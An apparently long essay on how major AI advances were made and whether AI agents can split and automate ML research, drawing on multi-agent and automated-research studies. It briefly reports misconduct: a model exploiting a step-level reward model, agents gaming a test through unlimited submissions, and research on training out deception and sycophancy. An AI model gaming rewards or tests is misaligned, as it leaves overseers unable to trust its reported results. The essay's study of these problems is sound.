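Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student in Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. A fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, had written very fast GPU code for a small image dataset, and Sutskever saw that the code could handle ImageNet. In Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough*, Sutskever calls this "a highly non-obvious realization at the time." Their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, resisted at first because people would still have to label the network's training images.

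The engineering took Krizhevsky about a year, with six months to match existing results and another six to reach the winning score. The network was too big for one GPU's memory, so he put half of its filters on each of two GPUs, which exchanged data only at certain layers. A training run then took five or six days instead of weeks or months, but at that speed one machine could still complete only 60 to 70 full runs in a year.

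The team could test some components faster. In one test on small images, a four-layer network learned about six times as fast with a newer activation function. An agent could have done many of these tests and much of the tuning, but someone first had to choose the project and keep going through six months without a gain. Hinton distinguished the two contributions when he told Hsu, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work."

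Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a home computer in his bedroom. The large investment was in the dataset, ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, people doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. Li continued for more than two years despite negative feedback and a strained research budget, a decision that no existing benchmark score could have justified.

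### Residual networks

By 2014 the best ImageNet networks had about 20 layers, and adding many more made them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that a deeper network should be able to fit the training data at least as well as a shallower one, because it could copy the shallower network and have its extra layers pass their input along unchanged. In practice, training didn't find that solution.

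Their remedy was a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the block learns. If it is best for a block to leave x unchanged, it only has to learn F = 0. The table gives the resulting error rates on ImageNet.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| With shortcuts | 27.9% | 25.0% |

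The idea behind residual networks was partly new. He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, had already found that adding layers could reduce accuracy. Seven months before the residual network paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, trained networks with hundreds of layers by using shortcuts with adjustable gates. Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gates and showed that accuracy could rise with much greater depth. They noted that highway networks had not demonstrated such gains beyond 100 layers.

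Much of this work would fit into benchmark-sized tasks. Kaiming He and colleagues also showed the problem and the remedy on tiny images, using networks of 20 to 56 layers with under a million parameters, trained on two GPUs. But the comparison had to include deep networks. At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up learning but barely changed the final error, so a test at that depth alone could have led a team to drop them.

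Xiangyu Zhang, one of ResNet's inventors, describes a less direct route in Xi'an Jiaotong University's Chinese-language profile *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*. Zhang spent months studying GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, and decided that it trained well because it contained one short path. He designed a complicated "fractal" network that always kept such a path. Kaiming He thought it was too complex and suggested looking for a simpler form. Zhang then asked how short the shortest path could be and found that it could have zero layers.

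Microsoft's researchers had a method that worked before the company had settled on why it worked. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, told TechRadar in *How Microsoft beat Google at understanding images with machine learning* that training signals had become too weak as they passed back through many layers, and that shortcuts fixed this. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* had argued that vanishing signals were unlikely to be why deep networks without shortcuts trained poorly, because the signals in those networks were healthy.

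The largest network had 152 layers and took two weeks to train on eight GPUs, using software Zhang had written to run across several chips. The training run was a modest commitment and the team had small experiments to support it, but the size of the gain still surprised them. "We even didn't believe this single idea could be so significant," said Jian Sun, who led the project, in Microsoft's announcement of the result.

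### The Transformer

Most of the Transformer's parts were already in use, although Clark treats it as a rare exception to routine engineering. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) lists earlier models that used self-attention, which is attention among the words of a single text. The Transformer also puts a residual shortcut, another existing technique, around each of its main calculations. Jakob Uszkoreit's new proposal was to rely on attention and drop recurrent networks such as the LSTM. He had trouble interesting colleagues in it, even after a smaller version had worked.

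The standard model took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs. The researchers scored it with BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Their ablations changed one or a few settings at a time, and the table shows some of the English-to-German results.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 |
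| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) | 24.6 |
| Learned word positions instead of fixed ones | 25.7 |
| Larger model, trained for longer | 26.4 |

The full set has 18 Transformer variants besides the standard and larger models. If each took 12 hours, one machine could run them all in nine days. An agent could easily run these tests today, but they refine a Transformer that already works. None of them removes the residual connections or restores recurrence.

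Participants in the Transformer project later recalled that their early model only matched the alternatives until Noam Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project, joined it and wrote his own version of the code. Jakob Uszkoreit thought that a few experienced people had to implement ideas like self-attention very carefully before those ideas showed any promise. A benchmark score for the early code would have depended more on the quality of the implementation than on the quality of the idea.

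The team then worked mostly by fast trial and error, adding and removing components in many combinations. They traced at least one puzzling result to a mistake in masking, the step that stops the model from looking ahead at words it has yet to predict. Vaswani and colleagues credit two team members with a new codebase that greatly sped up the research.

Model size also mattered. The standard Transformer, which trained in 12 hours, scored 27.3 BLEU on the final English-to-German test, beating every earlier system. On English to French it scored only 38.1, below the 40.6 of the best earlier single model. The larger Transformer, which trained for three and a half days, scored 41.8. A team that tested only the standard model on French would have thought recurrent networks were better.

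The original Transformer project needed little compute and got little attention from Google's executives. Shazeer proposed training a huge Transformer to organize the company's search information, but Google didn't take up the plan. OpenAI made the large commitment. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, suggested that Alec Radford work with the new design, which led to the GPT models.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

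GPT-3 (2020) needed little new design. It was a Transformer much like OpenAI's GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The case for building it came largely from scaling laws. Researchers at Baidu had reported smooth relationships between error and size in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured them for Transformers. With enough training text, they found

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

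where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), a reduction of about 5 percent. Each of the smaller runs behind this formula is a self-contained task with a score. The prediction held up well, as GPT-3's loss stayed close to the expected curve.

The loss curve didn't show what the model would be able to do at a lower loss. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. With such examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, while a 13-billion-parameter version was right only about half the time. Testing small models more carefully would not have revealed how useful the largest one would be.

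Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, about 14,000 times as many as training the larger English-to-German Transformer. The model was too large for one chip, so engineers split its layers, and the calculations within each layer, across many chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Because of a bug, the software that removed test questions from the training data missed some of them, and OpenAI decided that retraining would cost too much. Hugging Face could afford to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens, but a frontier company may have only one attempt.

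OpenAI's leaders had good evidence that a larger model would predict text better, but much weaker evidence that the improvement would be worth the money. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in the company in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

### Instruction tuning with human feedback

GPT-3 could continue a text but often ignored what a user asked for. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) reduced this problem in three stages. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

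The method was several years old. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had used human preferences to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, and by 2020 OpenAI had used them to improve summaries. The work divides fairly well into subtasks because each stage has a clear output. Human judgments are less reliable than a unit test, since two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time. The reward model scores answers faster than contractors can, but OpenAI's summary experiments had shown that people liked the results less when training pushed that score too high.

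Integration also caused problems. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some older skills, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some ordinary pre-training reduced these declines but didn't eliminate them all. It worked better than a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the text people disliked most. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it ended.

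Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, and training even the largest InstructGPT took under 2 percent of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had these comparisons before it made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. It released ChatGPT, which it trained with similar methods, that November.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Researchers had already shown that models do better when they write out their steps, and had trained models on the reasoning that led them to correct answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time per question. That result is a good reason to use more compute, but OpenAI has published little about how the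 project began or what evidence first persuaded its leaders.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in more detail in January 2025. It took a large pre-trained model and rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check for mathematics and code. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, up from 15.6 percent before this training. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example solutions and further stages of training to produce R1.

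DeepSeek also reported abandoning two approaches. One was a reward model that scored every step of the reasoning. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and the language model learned to exploit the scores. The other was a tree search like those used in game-playing programs, which try many possible moves and follow the promising ones. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to identify promising partial solutions. It cautioned that both approaches might still work for others.

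Automatic scoring made this project suitable for agents in many ways, but small experiments could have been misleading. DeepSeek later disclosed that its first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the mathematics contest, and that it then moved to larger models. After R1 became public, researchers at Berkeley got a 3-billion-parameter model to show similar behavior on simple number puzzles for about $30. A small test was therefore possible, but it needed an easier problem and was much easier to design once people knew that the method worked.

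DeepSeek put the cost of this training at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it had reported for the final training run of the base model. The base model was therefore the larger expense, and the company would have wanted it anyway.

### Comparing the cases

| Advance | Was the idea new? | What could someone test in hours? | Engineering and integration | Large commitment and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
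| AlexNet | Mostly not | Components, on small images | Fast GPU code and a year of tuning | Li's dataset, against common opinion |
| Residual networks | Partly | Depth and shortcuts, on small images | Software for several GPUs | Two weeks on eight GPUs, after small tests |
| Transformer | Partly | Most variants, overnight | Careful implementation | OpenAI, after the original results |
| GPT-3 | Mostly not | Scaling curves, but not new abilities | Training across a large cluster | OpenAI and Microsoft, partly from scaling laws |
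| Instruction tuning | Mostly not | Training stages, with human scoring | Protecting older skills | Little compute; human preferences |
| Reasoning models | Partly | Answer checking, but small models could mislead | Several stages of training | OpenAI's evidence is private; DeepSeek built on an existing model |

Residual networks best fit the view that research is a chain of small tasks. Small experiments revealed the problem, confirmed the fix and justified the larger run. Instruction tuning also fits fairly well, although people had to score the model's outputs. GPT-3 fits worst, because its most important result appeared only at full size, in a run that OpenAI couldn't repeat.

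The other three cases can support either side. Someone who expects agents to automate research could point out that AlexNet and the Transformer combined known parts, and that most of the hours went into trying variations. With enough runs, agents might have reached the same combinations without special insight. Similar work by other groups supports this argument. DanNet came a year before AlexNet, highway networks preceded residual networks by months, and Moonshot published a reasoning model with a similarly simple training method in the same month as R1. If several groups are close to an idea, finding it probably doesn't depend on one exceptional person.

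A skeptic could reply that each project looked unpromising for a long time. AlexNet trailed existing methods for six months, the first Transformer was no better than competing models, and DeepSeek's small models failed. An agent that dropped ideas after a few poor scores would have dropped all three. A more patient agent would do better only if it could distinguish these projects from the many bad ideas that also score poorly.

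### Selection and hindsight

The histories cover only successes, so they are poor evidence of how well anyone could tell which unlikely ideas would work. Suppose 100 researchers each pursue an idea with a 2 percent chance of working. About two will succeed, and both will seem to have had excellent judgment, even if all 100 chose equally well. Sutskever and Uszkoreit may have had better judgment than their colleagues, but six successful projects are weak evidence of it.

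Selection also makes small tests look more reliable than they are. Companies rarely scale up an idea that fails early tests, so an idea that would have worked only in a large model usually leaves no record. R1 is unusual because DeepSeek tried larger models even after early tests failed.

Papers give a simplified account of the research. The residual network paper goes straight from a puzzle to a solution and leaves out Zhang's fractal network. This makes the work look more like a list of subtasks than it was for the people doing it. Participants' recollections add some of the missing detail, but participants often give them years later, when they know which moments turned out to matter, and they may exaggerate their own part.

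A research step that seems obvious now may have seemed unlikely to work given the evidence at the time. Replacing recurrence with attention is a short programming task for an agent today, but in 2016 it was one of many possible changes to a translation system, and experienced researchers doubted it. Asking a current agent to rediscover the Transformer wouldn't settle whether agents can make such choices, because its training data contains many descriptions of it. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before the discovery and include ideas from the same period that failed.

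## Planning a project and dividing it among agents

Before anyone could test the Transformer, its inventors had to turn a broad idea into code to write and experiments to run. When several agents share such a project, a person or an agent has to divide it, brief each agent on its part and combine the results.

### What delegation requires

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a faster program to feed text to a model during training. The agent needs a goal, such as 20 percent more text per second. It needs an interface, meaning how the program must read files and pass text on, so that the rest of the training software still works. It also needs context it couldn't guess, such as the fact that the shared storage slows down when full. A test of completion might run the new program long enough to expose gradual slowdowns and check that it supplies the same text in the same order as the old one.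 The team also needs a way to merge the program into the shared code and rerun the tests it might affect.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of a broken interface. One agent renames a data field while another writes code that uses the old name. Each agent's work looks correct in its own copy of the code, and the two sets of changes merge without a conflict, but the combined program fails. A benchmark that tests agents one at a time can't detect this kind of failure.

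The instructions for a lead agent in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) recommend giving each helper "exact files, exact question, exact stop condition." They also tell the lead agent never to assume that a helper succeeded.

### Testing a new attention variant

Suppose a company is considering sliding-window attention, with a window of 4,000 tokens, for three of every four layers in its next model. On a text of 128,000 tokens, a windowed layer makes about a sixteenth as many comparisons as a full layer, so attention across all layers takes about 30 percent of the computation it would take if every layer were full. On a text of 8,000 tokens, it takes about 81 percent. The project might divide as follows.

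| Unit | Test of completion | Could an agent do it from a brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the new layer | Matches the old layer when the window covers the whole text | Yes |
| Run ablations at three small sizes | Loss for both designs, with tuned settings and repeated runs | Yes |
| Write a fast kernel | Same output as the simple version, and speed on the company's chips | Yes |
| Choose tests for long texts | No quick one, since a missing test may go unnoticed | Partly |
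| Train at an intermediate size | Loss and long-text scores | Mostly, if chips are available |
| Combine with other teams' changes | Repeat of the earlier tests on the new baseline | Partly |
| Decide whether to use it | None | It could recommend, but someone must weigh the results |

The company couldn't sensibly assign all of these on the first day. If the new design matches the old one at the smallest size but falls further behind at each larger size, the intermediate run would probably waste compute. The team would instead need to find out which layers need full attention, which was not in the plan. If the loss is equal but the model can't find facts in long texts, the team would need a different experiment.

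Agents have changed plans like this themselves. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, agents tried to improve a small language model within a fixed training time. Most of the model's layers used short attention windows, which should have saved time, but an agent responsible for speed found that these layers ran on slow software. It switched them to full attention, which could use a faster kernel. Later agents used the saved time to train on more text, and over the whole project the model's benchmark score rose from 0.162 to 0.224.

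The company could set a rule in advance for the final decision, such as going ahead if attention takes at most half the computation and no long-text score falls by more than one point. Such a rule is easy to apply when the results are clear. But if computation falls by 70 percent and one score falls by 1.5 points, someone who knows how customers use long texts has to decide whether the rule was too strict.

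### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Agents can run out of tasks they can do separately partway through a project, as they did in an Anthropic experiment in early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. No agent managed the others. Each one picked a task, wrote a small file to claim it and merged its finished work into the shared code.

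This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different small program. The agents then got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which Carlini calls "one giant task." All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

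Carlini's solution was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let different agents fix different bugs in different files. Like the clicks in Simon's safe example, the test gave feedback on part of the problem at a time. However, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

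Swapping in trusted parts to find a fault works only if every part has a trusted version and the old and new parts are interchangeable. Training software often meets both conditions, so engineers could run a new training system with the old data loader and see whether the fault disappears. A new model design usually doesn't meet them. A model's layers learn together, so engineers can't replace half of them with layers from an older model and expect the rest to work. There is also no trusted version of a model better than any yet built.

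The compiler project was also unusually well specified. Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Near the end, new features and fixes frequently broke existing features, and Carlini could not fully solve this.

### Equal agents, planners and managers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also started with agents of equal status. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents claimed tasks through a shared file and often held their claims too long, so 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then tried removing the locks on the file. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

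Cursor's next design separated planning from doing. Planner agents explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finishes one task without coordinating with other workers, and a judge agent decides after every cycle whether to continue. Using this design, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor had also added an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it created bottlenecks and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Lin gives no test scores for the browser, and the amount of code is weak evidence of how well the browser works.

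Carlini's agents may have managed without planners because failing tests showed them what work remained. Cursor's agents had to work out what to do next, and when all the agents had equal roles, none took responsibility for the hard parts.

A manager can also make a team worse. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of ten agents that shared a forum with teams in which one agent assigned all the work. The managed teams did worse on all three tasks with reported results. On a groundwater problem, the average forum team scored 76.5, while the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4. Managed workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. In these tasks, every agent was trying to raise the same score, so sharing a good solution mattered more than dividing the work. A planner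 has more to do when the project is a browser, which has many different parts.

### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same total number of steps for each. The table shows the teams' average success relative to the single agents' on five of the benchmarks.

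| Type of task | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, different agents could read company filings and news at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team with a manager assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it. The team's messages used up steps it needed for the task.

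Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, so many tasks that once benefited from a team may no longer need one. But the comparison fixed the total number of steps, so it doesn't measure the value of finishing sooner, and a company might accept a slightly worse result if it arrives in a tenth of the time.

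*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination more directly with 652 programming tasks. Each task was to add two features to a program, and people had confirmed that the two could work together. Either one agent added both features, or two agents added one each, working in separate copies of the code and able to message each other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent.

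On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that could fail. But if each feature had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have fallen only to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, so the agents probably also interfered with one another.

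Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines but did not raise their success rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and found that the most common cause, at 42 percent, was that an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work didn't exist.

Newer models may coordinate better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the best coding agents averaged up to 21.93 points in the cooperative card game Hanabi, compared with 17.5 for an earlier method based on language models. Weaker models did worse. But Hanabi has fixed rules and few possible moves, so it is much simpler than merging changes to a training system.

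Larger teams also need more coordination, as Brooks found with programmers. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

### Teams on machine learning projects

Dividing machine learning work clearly saves time when agents can run experiments in parallel. In another project in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents*, people assigned ten agents to areas such as the optimizer and the tokenizer. After 200 trials, the specialists had cut a small language model's loss by 0.73 percent, compared with 0.60 percent for ten agents without specialties and 0.52 percent for one agent alone. The differences in loss could be chance, since each figure comes from one run. But the specialists finished their trials in about 11 hours, while the single agent needed about 88.

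How agents combine their work affects what they find. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems for improving a small language model. In one, three agents tried separate changes, and a coordinator then tried to merge the successful ones, keeping the merged version only if it beat the best single change. In the other, a relay, specialists edited the same code in turn before any training. Over 50 rounds of five-minute training runs, the coordinator's system found seven improvements and the relay found three. But the separate agents kept shrinking the same part of the network, while the relay changed the attention windows and the learning-rate schedule together. The relay's code broke more often. Both systems used models that are weak by current standards.

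Wang and colleagues found that many small teams usually did better than either one large team or many separate agents. Splitting 100 agents into ten equal teams gave a better result than running them separately on 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams did better on each of those. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

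μ + σ × a(N)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and a(N) is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a machine learning task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are therefore

100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7

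10 teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The measured advantage was slightly larger, at 17 percent instead of 13. This approach needs an automatic score to pick the best team, and a project like choosing the next model's architecture has no such score.

On MLE-bench, the set of past machine learning contests, a strong agent may not need a team. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested a single agent with 24 hours and a few basic tools. It matched or beat four systems that were more elaborate, with every frontier model tested. On 14 of the contests, it won medals 55.7 percent of the time. When encouraged to delegate to helpers, it won them 45.2 percent of the time, though the margins of error overlap. Three agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages won medals only 33.3 percent of the time. They would have reached 53.0 percent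 if they had always submitted their best entry, so most of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong one.

### Whether dividing the work is the hard part

Skeptics argue that dividing a project into tasks is the hard part of research, and that benchmarks leave this part out by supplying ready-made tasks. The compiler experiment supports this view. Sixteen agents were stuck on the kernel until Carlini thought of using GCC, and most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the environment. People also chose the specialists' areas in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* and designed Cursor's system of planners and workers. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of agents' output.

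But agents now do much of the dividing themselves. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes how the main agent in products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can split a task and assign the parts to helpers. According to Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.5, the company trained that model to direct up to 100 helpers without predefined roles. At first the model tended to do everything itself. It could also learn to create helpers for no useful purpose, because early training rewarded working in parallel. A review titled *Kimi K2.5* reports Moonshot's results on a test of difficult web searches, where accuracy rose from 60.6 percent with one agent to 78.4 percent with helpers. Companies can therefore train models to divide work, at least when the final answer is easy to score.

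Combining the results may be harder than dividing the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as managers that had to leave all the work to helpers. The 400 problems included downloading files, finding the causes of software failures and writing surveys of research papers. A language model graded how well each manager split the problem, assigned the parts and merged the results, and merging consistently got the lowest grades. None of these problems was frontier AI research, but the pairs in *CooperBench* and the parallel agents on MLE-bench also had trouble combining separate work into one good result.

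Longer benchmark tasks already require some planning, since an agent has to break a 27-hour assignment into steps, but the goal and the final test still come with the task. An agent in charge of the attention project would have to write some of the tests itself, including the ones for long texts, and might not find out that it had missed an important one until after the large training run.

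## Changing research to suit AI agents

A company that uses agents can reorganize its research so that more of it consists of cheap experiments with automatic scores. Teams divide research the way they do partly because skilled people's time is scarce. A researcher who can test only a few ideas a month thinks hard about which ones to try and keeps much of the reasoning in memory. If agents can run hundreds of tests a day, another way of working may be better. On this argument, a skeptic has to show that research resists being split into benchmark-sized tasks both as people do it now and in any other form that would be effective.

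The rearrangement uses more compute to make up for weaker judgment. Suppose an expert's idea takes $2,000 of working time and succeeds one time in ten, while an agent's idea costs $20 and succeeds one time in a hundred. If testing an idea costs c dollars, the cost per success is

expert: (c + 2,000) / 0.10 = 10c + 20,000

agent: (c + 20) / 0.01 = 100c + 2,000

A success costs the same with agents as with the expert when each test costs $200. At $10 per test, a success costs $3,000 with agents and $20,100 with the expert. At $10,000 per test, a success costs about $1 million with agents and $120,000 with the expert. So the case for rearranging research to suit agents depends on finding tests that are cheap and informative.

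### What a company would change

Suppose a team wants agents to improve the filters for its training text. It first needs a proxy, a measurement that takes little compute and stands in for the real goal, such as the error of a small model after ten minutes of training. Engineers put the test text, the scoring program and the time limit in files that agents can't edit, which keeps the scores comparable. They also give agents a standard way to start a run, so nobody has to request chips or repair an installation each time. Every agent records its attempts and their results, including failures, where other agents can read them. People choose the proxy, decide which results deserve a larger test and inspect the changes that score best.

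### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small system of this kind, called Autoresearch, in March 2026. It has three main files. One prepares the data and scores the model, and nobody changes it. The agent edits the second, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A person writes the agent's instructions in the third. Each run lasts five minutes, so an agent can try about 12 changes an hour and compare very different designs on equal terms. The time limit also favors changes that help early in training.

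*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applying all 20 made a larger but still fairly small model train 11 percent faster. According to *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, a gu-log blog post about the trial, the agent experimented on a 12-layer model, the larger model had 24 layers, and the gains added up.

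The test on the larger model is important because it helps distinguish real improvements from chance ones. If none of the 700 changes had any effect but 3 percent looked better by chance, the agent would still have kept 21. Those 21 wouldn't make a different model train faster.

Karpathy expects every frontier company to have many agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. He concedes that this is much more complex at scale, since autoresearch had only 630 lines of code, but calls the rest "just engineering." His plan assumes that improvements found on small models carry over to larger ones, and they often don't.

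Some critics replied that companies had used automated search for years under the name AutoML. Those systems mostly chose changes at random or by evolutionary methods, but an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis. If a run fails because the updates to the model became too large, an agent can also read the log, lower the learning rate and try again, whereas a search that looks only at scores may abandon the whole approach.

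Agents still seem to need new ideas from people. Prime Intellect found in its NanoGPT speedrun experiment that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to invent methods, and needed new human records to keep improving. One agent could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied a similar loop to software Google already used. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns a score. Gemini models propose edits, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the next round.

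One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, using matrix shapes collected from real use. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind said that this kind of optimization had previously taken months of engineering and now took days.

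By Amdahl's law, those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time. Still, a 1 percent saving on a frontier run is worth a lot of money. The task also avoided the usual weakness of proxies, because the evaluator timed the kernel on the kind of chip Google wanted to speed up. Most ideas for making a model more capable have no such direct test.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

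The safety experiment that Clark mentions was a more open-ended trial. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak one that makes mistakes. This is a small version of a problem people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

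where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher model half a billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Each agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments, submit predictions for scoring and share their findings and code with each other.

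Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did best with little supervision of how they worked. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full training runs, while those without one first ran a small test of an idea's main assumption. But without the starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress.

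The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many entries as they liked to the same test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives results on tasks the agents had not worked on. Their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where its score was about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse.

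Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The method relied on the strong model already having clear preferences between answers, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. But this was only one trial, the method was not the best one (it had scored 0.78), and the researchers tried only a simple way of reading the model's preferences. The trial shows that a method can depend on the model and data it was developed with, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

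### A second attempt with more tests

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), got better results with larger models. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tested each one in about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared a leaderboard and a forum.

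The researchers made it harder for a method to satisfy the proxy by accident. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and 10 percent on a fourth, the ordinary average is 70 percent but the geometric mean is 52 percent. A method failed outright if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the benchmark that the researchers reserved for the final check.

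The best methods improved results on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers let agents optimize only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This supports the idea that some methods fail to transfer because the proxy is too narrow, a problem a company can fix. But the largest model in these transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

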